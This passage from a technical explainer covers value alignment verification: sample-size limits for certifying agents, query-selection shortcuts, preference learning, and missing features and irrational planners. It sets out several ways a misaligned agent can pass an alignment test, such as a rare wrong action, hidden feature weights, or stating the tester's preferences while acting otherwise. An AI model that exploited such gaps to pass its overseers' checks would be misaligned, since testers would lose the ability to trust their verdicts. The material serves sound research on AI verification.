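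Accepting a small risk of a false pass does not solve the problem, because some misaligned agents are much harder to catch than the random one. Suppose an agent does what the tester wants in every state but one, where it takes a wrong action with probability η. The agent is not exactly aligned, however small η is, but in a test of n questions it gives only right answers with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ, which is 99.9 per cent for η = 0.000001 and n = 1,000. Adaptive questions don't help, because the tester has no reason to treat the agent differently from an aligned one until it gives a wrong answer.

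As η shrinks, the changed agent's chance of passing approaches the original's. A tester who wants to pass at least 95 per cent of exactly aligned agents must therefore accept a false-pass rate of 95 per cent, or arbitrarily close to it, for some misaligned ones. Passing 95 per cent of agents at random, without any queries, would give the same guarantee.

The argument depends on policies that involve chance. If the tester knows that the agent always takes the same action in the same state, one question per state is enough. Without further assumptions, the tester must still ask about every state in which a wrong action exists, as with the rule "always right". No finite number of answers can prove that the agent never varies its action in the same state, so the tester has to know this from some other source.

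### What clean tests can show

Certification becomes possible again if the tester allows a small loss, since an agent that errs once in a million times may then count as aligned. Suppose that no single wrong action reduces the tester's return by more than 9, as in the hall with two doors, and that γ = 0.9. An agent that errs with probability at most p in every state loses at most 9p per step, and 9p/(1 − 0.9) = 90p in total. If an agent loses more than 0.9 from some starting point, it must therefore err more than 1 per cent of the time in at least one state. It would give 299 right answers in a row in that state less than 5 per cent of the time. The tester can therefore certify any fixed policy in a gridworld with 1,000 states by asking 299 times in each, for a total of 299,000 queries, whereas three reward queries are enough for a rational agent whose rewards depend on three known features.

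A tester who can't visit every state can draw situations at random and count failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. The limit is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Twenty passes out of twenty make a random agent very unlikely, but they only show that the failure rate is below 14 per cent. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million tests with no failures. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total for the same limit.

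Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet was no worse, its developer would have had to drive it 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths. By the same formula, that record was compatible with a fatality rate about 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

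These calculations assume that the tester knows nothing about the car beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, a reliability researcher objected that nobody would build a vehicle without taking many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a tester is 90 per cent sure from other evidence that an agent never fails, and fears that otherwise its failure rate is just over one in a million. About 750,000 clean tests raise that confidence to 95 per cent, a quarter of the number needed without the earlier evidence, but the tester then has to justify the initial 90 per cent.

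Requiring zero failures also rejects many good agents. If the limit is one failure per million tests, an agent that fails once in 2 million is twice as reliable as it needs to be, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million tests without a failure.

*Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (Wang, 2026) analyses a test that limits the chance of wrongly passing or wrongly failing an agent. The tester sets a target, such as 95 per cent correct answers, and a lower baseline, such as 90 per cent. The test should pass agents at or above the target and fail agents at or below the baseline, each with at most a chosen probability of error. Either verdict is acceptable for agents in between.

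The tester keeps a running score. With a target of p₁ and a baseline of p₀, each right answer adds ln(p₁/p₀) and each wrong answer adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. For a target of 95 per cent and a baseline of 90 per cent, these values are 0.054 and −0.693, so one wrong answer cancels about 13 right ones. If the tester allows a 5 per cent chance of error, testing stops when the score reaches 3.66 or −3.66. An agent can pass with 68 right answers in a row or fail with six wrong answers in a row. The table applies Wang's upper bound on average test length to agents that meet the target.

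| Baseline | Target | Allowed chance of a wrong verdict | Average number of answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 261 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.5% | 400 |
| 94% | 95% | 5% | 4,105 |

Greater confidence is cheap, because the cost grows only with the logarithm of the allowed error. A finer distinction is expensive, because the cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the thresholds. Wang also proves that, as the allowed error shrinks, no test can do substantially better if all questions are equally revealing, even when the tester chooses them adaptively. (Wang counts the cost in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the number of answers has to be multiplied by the average cost of an exchange.)

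The inverse-square rule holds when both thresholds are well below 100 per cent. Close to 100 per cent, a single wrong answer is strong evidence against the agent, so about 3/p tests without a failure can establish a failure rate below p. Far more tests would be needed if the number grew with 1/p².

These tests all measure average behaviour over the situations the tester samples. Suppose an agent always fails in a situation that comes up once in 10 million draws. It will pass a test of 3 million questions 74 per cent of the time, and it should pass, because its failure rate is below one in a million. But it may still be badly misaligned by Brown and colleagues' definition, which covers every state, and it will fail often if its owner moves it somewhere the situation is common. The figures also assume that the agent acts the same way in a test as in use, which may not be true of a language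 model.

Passing every test does not identify an agent's reward function either. The agent with weights (−1, −3) would pass three million runs in the gridworld with four corridors, because it goes wrong only in other gridworlds.

### Three ways to choose the states

If the agent is rational and shares the tester's features, its action in one state is evidence about what it will do in others, so a few well-chosen states may be enough to test its alignment. Brown and colleagues propose three shortcuts for choosing these states. In each, the tester accepts any action that is optimal under their own reward function. An exactly aligned agent takes only such actions, so it always passes, but some misaligned agents also pass.

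A small gridworld shows how this happens. The tester's weights are again −1 for white and −4 for grey, and every route ends. At the first junction, the robot can take a side corridor or enter an anteroom, which carries no reward or penalty and leads to two more corridors. A separate junction offers two other routes. One agent has weights (−1, 1) and likes grey cells, and another has weights (1, −1) and likes white ones.

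| Decision | Options, with the tester's reward | Tester | Agent (−1, 1) | Agent (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | Anteroom (−3 at best); 1 white and 1 grey (−5) | Anteroom | Anteroom | Anteroom |
| Anteroom | 3 white (−3); 1 white and 2 grey (−9) | 3 white | 1 white and 2 grey | 3 white |
| Separate junction | 3 white (−3); 5 white (−5) | 3 white | 3 white | 5 white |

#### Critical states

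A tester can use fewer queries by testing the agent only in states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold t. The choice between speeding up a little and slowing down hardly matters on an empty highway, but it matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard.

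Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot by showing them what it does in the states that are critical according to its own Q-values. This can hide a serious fault, because if a car's Q-values don't mark red lights as critical, the display will leave them out. In an experiment with 72 people, participants trusted a Pong-playing program much less after seeing it make a wrong move in a critical state, but leaving out a critical state did not significantly change their ratings. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by using the tester's Q-values to select the states.

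In the gridworld above, the best action beats the average by 3 in the anteroom and by 1 at each junction. With t = 2, the tester asks only about the anteroom. This catches the agent that likes grey but passes the one that likes white, which then loses 2 at the separate junction. Lowering t to 0.5 adds both junctions and catches both agents. In a large gridworld, however, a low threshold selects many states that matter for the same reason, such as every square next to the water, so the tester keeps asking the same thing.

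Averaging can also obscure a single very bad action. If one action out of 100 is worth 50 less than the others, and the others are equally good, the best action beats the average by only 0.5. A state with two actions whose values differ by 2 scores 1, so it counts as more critical.

#### States along teaching demonstrations

The tester can turn the demonstrations that would best teach their reward function into questions, instead of choosing questions by the stakes. The tester selects these demonstrations with Brown and Niekum's SCOT algorithm, withholds the actions and asks the agent what it would do at each state.

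In the example, SCOT would choose one path from the first junction through the anteroom and another from the separate junction. The tester then asks about all three decisions and catches both agents. SCOT avoids much of the repetition of critical states, but it takes more computation. The tester may also have to ask about every state on a long path when only one or two matter.

#### States taken from the polytope

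Of the three, the one that needs the fewest questions per inequality removes the redundant inequalities from the aligned reward polytope and asks for one action in each state that supplied a remaining inequality. With w₁ for white and w₂ for grey, the first junction gives 2w₁ − w₂ > 0, the anteroom gives 2w₁ − 2w₂ > 0 and the separate junction gives −2w₁ > 0. Twice the first inequality plus the third gives the second, so the tester drops the anteroom's inequality and asks only about the two junctions.

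The agent that likes grey passes this test. At the first junction it enters the anteroom, as the tester would, but only because it plans to take the grey route from there. It collects its two grey cells, and the tester gets −9 instead of −3.

This false pass results from a difference in policies, not from ties or chance. The inequality for the first junction compares the side corridor with entering the anteroom and then following the *tester's* policy. But a request for an action leaves the rest of the path up to the agent, so the agent weighs the side corridor against entering the anteroom and then following its *own* policy. A preference query would have exposed the difference, because the agent prefers the side corridor, worth 0 to it, to three white cells, worth −3.

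Ties can also cause false passes, whichever shortcut the tester uses, because an indifferent agent may take the right route when tested and the wrong one later. Repeating the query helps if the agent chooses at random each time, but it would not expose the agent that likes grey, which gives the same misleading answer every time.

### Results in random gridworlds

Brown and colleagues compared the shortcuts in randomly generated gridworlds with different numbers of states and features, checking each verdict against whether the agent was exactly aligned. Tests that used the agent's reward weights made no mistakes, as the theory predicts. Among the action tests, the one based on critical states needed by far the most questions and worked well only with a carefully tuned threshold. The tests based on teaching demonstrations and on states from the polytope were highly accurate and much shorter.

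Much of this comes from how each test grows. If the colours are scattered at random, a gridworld with four times as many cells has roughly four times as many critical states. The polytope test needs at most one state for each face, so with two features it never needs more than two states, however large the gridworld. With more features, both this test and the set of demonstrations can grow, because they have to cover the same inequalities.

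High accuracy in such simulations can mislead, because it depends on which agents take the test. In the gridworld with four corridors, only 7.4 per cent of possible weight directions lie in the polytope. If the agents' weights were drawn evenly from all directions, a tester who failed every agent would be right 92.6 per cent of the time. The false-pass rate is more informative for a safety test, but it also depends on which agents are simulated, because it is an average over them. Random weights almost never produce an exact tie, so simulations that use them provide little evidence about indifferent agents.

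Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, spent about two months reproducing the results. They rewrote the program from scratch and added gridworlds with more actions and with rewards that depend nonlinearly on features. They found high accuracy and low rates of false passes and false fails with few questions. The replication makes it unlikely that a programming error explains the original results, although they consulted the original code and wrote to its authors for details.

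More actions can make each answer more informative, since the agent rejects more alternatives with every choice. The effect of a nonlinear reward on the guarantee depends on where the nonlinearity enters. If the tester and the agent both square a feature before multiplying it by a weight, the squared feature is a new feature, and the inequalities are still linear in the weights. If the agent instead adds up its weighted features and then applies a nonlinear function to the total, the weights that guarantee alignment need not form a region with flat faces. The tester can still ask the same questions, but the proof for the polytope no longer applies.

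## A driving simulator in which the tester's own values must first be learned

In the gridworlds, the tester could write down a reward function. Brown and colleagues also built a driving test for implicit testers, who can't write one down. A program shows the tester pairs of drives to compare, then turns some of these pairs into questions for the agent, which doesn't have to state its rewards either.

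The experiments use the driving simulator from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Each question shows two trajectories of a car that can steer, brake and accelerate near another vehicle. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program cannot list the inequalities for every state and action as it can in a gridworld.

### Learning weights from comparisons

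Sadigh and colleagues chose comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to say how much reward it deserves. In their method, a form of active reward learning, rewards are again weighted sums of features, and the program starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights. Each answer raises the probability of the weights that make it likely and lowers the probability of the others. The program then uses the updated distribution to choose the next question.

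This requires a model of how people answer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a common one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If the two trajectories have the same reward, the person picks each half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time, and when they differ by 3, 95 per cent of the time. The scale of the weights matters because multiplying them all by ten would not change which trajectory the person prefers but would make errors much rarer. Bıyık and Sadigh limit the length of the weight vector to 1.

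Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that is guaranteed to remove the most volume from the distribution, whichever answer the person gives. If people never err, the best question splits the remaining weights in half. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule has a flaw when answers are noisy. If the two trajectories are identical, each answer has a probability of one half under any weights, so the update halves the probability of all weights alike. The rule counts this as removing half the volume, the most that any question with two options can guarantee, but the program learns nothing. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the rule works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a more useful one.

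They propose choosing the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over weights of H(answer, given the weights),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely and disagree about which trajectory is better. If each favours its trajectory by 3 units, the answer is worth 0.72 bits on average. If each favours it by only 0.1, the answer is worth less than 0.002 bits. Volume removal rates both questions the same.

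Bıyık and colleagues tried both rules with 15 people in two simulations, one of them the driving simulator, and with 12 people and a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule for each task, and on average people found the information-gain questions easier in all three. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the program learned from those questions. (Pairs that people cannot judge are a practical problem for robot training too. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, train a separate model to predict and avoid them.)

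Bıyık and colleagues also have the program stop asking questions when even the best one left isn't expected to bring enough information to justify asking it. This saves the tester's time, but it doesn't guarantee that the program has learned enough to write a reliable test.

### Halving an arc, with and without errors

Suppose only two features matter in the simulator: the car's progress, with weight w₁, and its closeness to the other vehicle, with weight w₂. Only the direction of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) affects which trajectory is better. The tester is known to want the car to make progress, so w₁ is positive and the possible directions form an arc of 180 degrees. Each question compares trajectory A with a trajectory B that stays farther from the other vehicle.

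| Question | A compared with B | Tester prefers | Inequality | Arc left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness alone | Same progress, 1 unit closer | B | −w₂ > 0 | 90° |
| One for one | 1 unit more progress, 1 unit closer | B | −w₁ − w₂ > 0 | 45° |
| 2.41 for one | 2.41 units more progress, 1 unit closer | A | 2.41w₁ + w₂ > 0 | 22.5° |

From these answers, the program can infer that the tester would give up between 1 and 2.41 units of progress to stay one unit farther away. Eight answers narrow the arc to 0.7 degrees. More features require more questions. In simulations with 10 to 30 features and no wrong answers, Mirenzi and Admoni needed about 1.6 questions per feature before the average cosine between the possible weights and the true ones reached 0.8. A teacher who knew the true weights and chose the comparisons needed about half as many.

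Now suppose the tester gives the wrong answer one time in ten. After a single error, the program discards the half of the arc that contains the tester's weights and cannot recover it with later questions. The program can guard against this by repeating each question before discarding anything.

| How often the program asks each of the eight questions | Total questions | Chance that the final arc contains the tester's weights |
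|---|---|---|
| Once | 8 | 43% |
| Three times, taking the majority | 24 | 80% |
| Five times, taking the majority | 40 | 93% |
| Seven times, taking the majority | 56 | 98% |
| Until one answer leads by three | 30 on average | 99% |

A program that keeps the whole distribution, instead of discarding half the arc at a time, can use fewer questions. But if 10 per cent of answers are wrong, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits, so gaining the same eight bits takes at least 15 questions on average.

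Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the error rate stays the same as the questions get harder. In the noisy-choice model, a tester errs 10 per cent of the time when the gap in reward is 2.2, and repeatedly halving the arc shrinks the gap. Suppose the features of two trajectories differ by a vector of length 3, and the tester's weights, of length 1, lie one degree from the line that divides the two answers. The gap is then 0.05 and the tester errs 49 per cent of the time. The program would have to repeat the question about 4,000 times for the majority to be right with 95 per cent probability. Repeating also helps only if the errors are independent, and a person who misjudges a pair once may well misjudge it again.

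### From answers to a test

Each answer gives an inequality that the agent's weights should satisfy. Brown and colleagues collect the answers with Bıyık and colleagues' method, then use a program to shorten the list. The program first removes duplicates, which occur because the method allows for errors and so sometimes repeats a question. It then drops every question for which the estimated gap between the two trajectories, under the tester's weights, is less than ε, since an agent within the tolerance might answer it differently. The tester's true weights are unknown, so the program estimates the gap from the mean of the distribution. Finally, it removes redundant inequalities by linear programming, as in the gridworlds. An agent passes if it gives the tester's answer to every remaining question.

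The program has to apply the tolerance before it removes redundant questions. Suppose its estimate lies in the middle of the 22.5-degree arc, with weights of 0.56 for progress and −0.83 for closeness. The estimated gaps are then 0.83 for "closeness alone", 0.28 for "one for one" and 0.51 for "2.41 for one". With ε = 0.3, the program drops "one for one" and keeps the other two, since neither is redundant. If it removed redundant questions first, it would delete "closeness alone", which the other two imply. Applying the tolerance would then leave only "2.41 for one", and an agent that likes driving close to other vehicles would pass.

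Brown and colleagues also tried keeping a question only when the gap was likely enough to exceed ε, and got similar results. Their formula drops a question if the probability that the gap exceeds ε is below δ, but the threshold should be 1 − δ to give the 1 − δ confidence they intend.

### Results with simulated and real preferences

In the main experiment, a simulated person with randomly chosen weights answered the questions. Brown and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, collected at least 1,000 answers each time, and built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of them, with tolerances from 0 to 5. Tests built from more answers were more accurate, but accuracy improved little beyond 50 answers. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions it was built from.

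The agents were 100,000 sets of weights scattered around the simulated person's own. The researchers adjusted the scatter so that, where possible, between 45 and 55 per cent of the agents were aligned. A test that failed every agent would therefore be right about only half of them.

The weakness is how they decided which agents were aligned. They counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with the true weights on all of the run's questions, more than 1,000 in total, except those that the tolerance excludes. The test questions came from the same list, so an aligned agent could fail the test only if the simulated person answered wrongly or the test included one of the excluded questions. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that six questions can replace a much longer questionnaire. Nobody computed how the agents would drive, so the result doesn't show that those that passed would lose at most ε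 in every state.

The six-question test is also one of the best from 2,040 combinations (51 tolerances, four numbers of answers and ten runs). A tester with a single set of answers would not know whether their test was one of the perfect ones.

Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot study with their own preferences. This time there were no true weights to compare with, so they drew agents from around the estimated weights, computed one optimal trajectory for each and watched it. If the driving looked reasonable, they counted the agent as aligned. Accuracy peaked at 72 per cent with a tolerance of about 1. Lower tolerances failed too many agents that had driven well, and higher ones passed too many that had not.

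The researchers had again aimed for a balanced set of agents, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The 28 per cent of verdicts counted as wrong may reflect errors in the labels as well as in the test. A single good drive doesn't show what an agent would do after a skid or a near miss, and the researchers call their labelling procedure "unjustified" for this reason. An agent that drove well and failed the test might have been misaligned in situations nobody watched, or it might have been a good driver that ranks two bad trajectories differently from the tester.

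### Why good learning questions make a strict test

As in the gridworlds, a comparison between two bad trajectories can help a program learn the tester's weights, but as a test question it can fail an agent that would never choose either. The tolerance does not prevent this, because one bad trajectory can be much worse than another. When Brown and colleagues generated questions at random and answered them with the estimated weights, the tests became so strict that almost no agent passed. They suggest comparing the best trajectory under the estimated weights with random worse ones instead, but leave this to future work.

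The gridworld with four corridors shows how different the two tasks are. Suppose the program is told only that the tester dislikes grey cells, so it again starts with an arc of 180 degrees. Four reliable answers narrow the arc to 11.25 degrees. The arc must then lie inside the aligned reward polytope, because the nearest face is 12.5 degrees from the tester's weights. All the weights in the arc have the same optimal policy, and the polytope's inequalities depend only on that policy. The program can therefore write the exact two-question test for the agent without the tester's exact weights.

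If the program instead keeps halving the arc until it is 0.7 degrees wide and then tests the agent with its own questions, it will reject 97 per cent of the directions that the polytope accepts. It will reject every misaligned agent, but also almost every aligned one.

An estimate can also score well on a measure of learning and still produce an unsafe test. Bıyık and Sadigh judge an estimate by the cosine of its angle to the true weights, where 1 is perfect. A cosine of 0.97 means an error of 14 degrees. In the corridors, this is enough to put the estimate outside the polytope, and the program would then write a test for an agent that goes the wrong way.

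A learner can aim for the right behaviour instead of the right weights. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose what it means for two reward functions to agree, such as ranking trajectories in the same order. Their program considers pairs of weights that are still possible and asks the question that should bring them closest to agreement. Once all the remaining weights agree in the chosen sense, further questions have no value. In experiments that included a simulated assistive robot and a language task, this method was up to 85 per cent better than information gain at learning rewards that transfer to new settings. The approach suits a tester who only needs the program to find the right policy, though Ellis and colleagues did not build tests for agents.

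### Features that the tester neglected

All these methods can go wrong if the tester pays too little attention to something they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to pay attention to it.

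Their program looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next. What counts as wide differs between features, so for each one the program simulates robots whose reward depends on it and robots whose reward does not, then compares the demonstrations with both groups. A language model helps exclude features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations.

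A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), uses comparisons instead. The program keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features the person handled consistently, discards what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the question with the largest information gain usually compares trajectories that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

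The researchers simulated a robot arm in two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distracting objects. They started with ten demonstrations in which one or two of the relevant features were neglected. They scored the learned weights by the true reward of the trajectories those weights ranked highest. On average, the new starting distribution scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a scene with two neglected features.

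Twelve people then tried all four combinations of old or new starting distribution, with or without an explanation. For each combination, they did two tasks and answered ten questions in each. Both changes improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although participants did not significantly prefer having them. The researchers had told everyone what to value, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. This gave the study a clear standard of success, which Brown and colleagues' pilot lacked, but it meant that participants were not expressing their own values. The program also received the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether it could find them.

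Telling people to concentrate on one feature can hide how they weigh it against the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the score with explanations rose at first and then declined, since the answers gave information only about the neglected feature. In the driving example, a tester who attends only to closeness would prefer B in all three comparisons, including "2.41 for one", and the arc would stay at 90 degrees. The program would learn that the tester dislikes driving close to other vehicles, but not how much progress they would give up to avoid it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the program learns more, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

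## Agents with unknown features or irrational choices

The coffee-carrying robot in the last section could ask about a neglected feature because that feature was already on its list. A feature missing from the list is harder to deal with. An agent can pass a test and still be misaligned if its reward function includes a missing feature, or if it does not choose what it likes best.

### A feature that never varies

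Suppose some cells hold vases, and a robot that crosses such a cell breaks the vase. The tester's weights are −1 for a white cell, −4 for a grey cell and −8 for a broken vase. An agent has the same weights for white and grey, but its weight for a broken vase is +8. The gridworld with four corridors contains no vases, so comparing north with east gives

(3w₁ + 0·w₃) − (w₁ + w₂ + 0·w₃) = 2w₁ − w₂ > 0.

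The vase weight w₃ does not appear in this inequality or in any other that can be derived from the corridors, so the agent can answer any number of questions correctly whatever its value of w₃.

This does no harm in the corridors, where there are no vases to break. But in another gridworld, the agent might have to choose between a route of three white cells and a route of five white cells with a vase on one of them. It would take the longer route because that earns it −5 + 8 = 3 instead of −3. The tester would then get −13 instead of −3. An agent with a vase weight of 800 would cross nearly 200 grey cells to reach one vase.

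The tester could expose both agents with one more question, whether they prefer a path with a vase to the same path without one, but only if the tester thinks to ask it. The test with two designed environments has a similar weakness. It does not use features, but it needs a complete list of states, and a tester who overlooks vases will treat a kitchen with a vase and one without as the same state.

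### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner who cannot see everything that the teacher's reward depends on. They measure the possible harm by the "teaching risk". Let w be the teacher's weights, rescaled to length 1, and let A be the matrix that turns the true features into the ones the learner sees. The teaching risk is

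ρ = the maximum of w·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Each v is a difference in feature totals that the learner cannot see, and ρ is the most that such a difference can be worth to the teacher. The weights (−1, −4, −8) have length 9, so the teaching risk is 8/9 (0.89) for a learner who sees everything except vases and 1/9 (0.11) for one who sees everything except white cells.

If the learner matches the teacher's totals for every feature it sees, its loss is at most ρ times the distance between the two lists of true totals. For example, a learner that matches the white and grey totals but breaks one extra vase loses 8/9 on the rescaled weights, or 8 on the original ones, which equals the bound.

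When the teaching risk is high, demonstrating the best policy can teach the learner poorly. In an example from Haug and colleagues, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The teaching risk is 1, the highest possible. The teacher's best policy is to go right and alternate between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. A learner that matches only the time the teacher spends in the middle cell may go left instead and average −0.75. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the teacher averages only 0.25, but the learner averages at least −0.25.

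In experiments with 100 features, the learner's results varied less as the teaching risk fell. Learners with a high risk often did well too, so the bound is pessimistic. Haug and colleagues also taught the learner one feature at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most. This worked much better than choosing at random and nearly as well as simulating the learner's progress with every possible feature.

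They also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's best policy is suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express. But the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a finite gridworld this set has corners, so the result can fail. For example, a robot that cannot see vases can still prefer three white cells to five white cells and a vase, as the teacher does.

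Teaching risk is not enough for certification because it misses features that only the agent cares about. If the tester doesn't care about vases, a learner who cannot see them has a teaching risk of zero, but an agent that loves breaking vases will still cross grey cells to reach them. The tester therefore also needs to know that the agent gives no weight to anything outside the tester's list, which answers about the listed features cannot show.

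### Learned features and detected gaps

Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption and defend it in three ways. First, the features can be complicated and can be learned by a neural network, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of them. Second, robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's input and ask what is missing. Third, a test based on imperfect features may still be a useful approximation.

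Learned features make it more likely that the feature list includes something like vases. But the tester and the agent must still use the same features, and if no test environment varies a learned feature, the test constrains it no more than a feature that was left out. The evidence for the third point is also weak, because it comes from the driving pilot study, where accuracy peaked at 72 per cent.

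The second point rests on work with robot arms. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot estimates how well any objective it can represent explains a person's demonstration or push, and uses this estimate to decide how to learn from it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) add a way for the person to teach the robot a missing feature, by guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for instance from right beside a vase to well away from it. In a user study reported in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants could teach good features this way.

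These methods help a robot that lacks a feature the person cares about. The vase-breaking agent instead cares about a feature that the tester lacks, but the tester could check its answers in a similar way. Suppose the agent prefers three white cells to five in one question, and five to three in another where the tester has overlooked a vase on the longer path. The first answer requires a negative w₁ and the second a positive one, so no weights fit both and the tester knows that something is missing. Once the tester has added vases to the list and asked about them, the guarantee holds again. If no question involves a vase, the answers all fit and the check does not reveal the omission.

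### Rational, perverse or indifferent

The next agent has no hidden features but isn't rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A rational planner picks the best option, a perverse one picks the worst, and an indifferent one follows a fixed policy whatever the rewards. The table shows four agents in the gridworld with four corridors.

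| Planner | Weights for white and grey | Corridor taken | Result of a weight query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | (−1, −4) | North | Pass |
| Perverse | (1, 4) | North | Fail |
| Indifferent | (0, 0) | North, by habit | Fail |
| Perverse | (−1, −4) | West | Pass |

The first two agents act identically in every gridworld, because the worst option under reversed rewards is the best option under the original ones. The indifferent agent also acts the same way if its habits happen to cover every gridworld. Observing the agents in more environments therefore does not help tell them apart, although it resolves much of the ambiguity for the rational agents in Amin and Singh's experiments.

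All three are aligned by Brown and colleagues' definition, which depends only on what a policy achieves. The dangerous agent is the fourth, which reports the tester's own weights and may state all the right preferences, but goes west and loses the tester 4. The tester can expose it by asking which corridor it would take. But if the tester cannot assume a particular planner, a right action in one state is no evidence about another, since the agent may plan well in one and badly in the other.

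Because agents can act alike for different reasons, a program has difficulty learning the tester's values from the tester's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour under some planner. A program that accepts all these explanations cannot limit the harm much by hedging. Suppose it has to choose between two options for a person, each with a reward anywhere from −1 to 1. The wrong choice can lose 2 units of reward, and flipping a coin can still give an expected loss of 1. The paper uses a theorem from earlier work showing that no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

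### Whether simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse and indifferent explanations, even though they seem contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy gives a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is always zero. A few lines can instead give a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever action the policy takes. Both explanations are therefore about as simple as possible. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes only a few lines,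 so the true explanation and its sign-reversed version are about equally simple.

If the agent is a simple robot that is rational, the true explanation may be as short as the contrived ones, but simplicity then can't tell them apart. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the true explanation is longer than the contrived ones because it must specify the strength of every bias. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on what counts as irrational, and people's judgements of this vary between cultures and even for the same person.

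The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which reversing a sign or searching for a maximum takes little code. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but that would require already knowing that explanation. Counting running time as well as code length does not help either, since the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy.

The argument also assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Simplicity may still help to predict behaviour in situations nobody has observed. Such predictions are useful to a tester who only wants to know how an agent will act, but a program does not learn the tester's values from them.

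Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. The same call is therefore consistent with two opposite reward functions. An observer could distinguish them by inspecting whether her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would have to know what the procedure's variables stand for.

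Alice's two possible motives come with different beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity by examining which actions remain possible in a changed environment when the observer doesn't know the agent's model of the world. Another approach is to weaken the assumption that the agent is rational. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) suppose that the agent acts badly at first and improves over time. They prove guarantees for some versions of this problem and show that none are possible for others.

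### What noisy choices reveal

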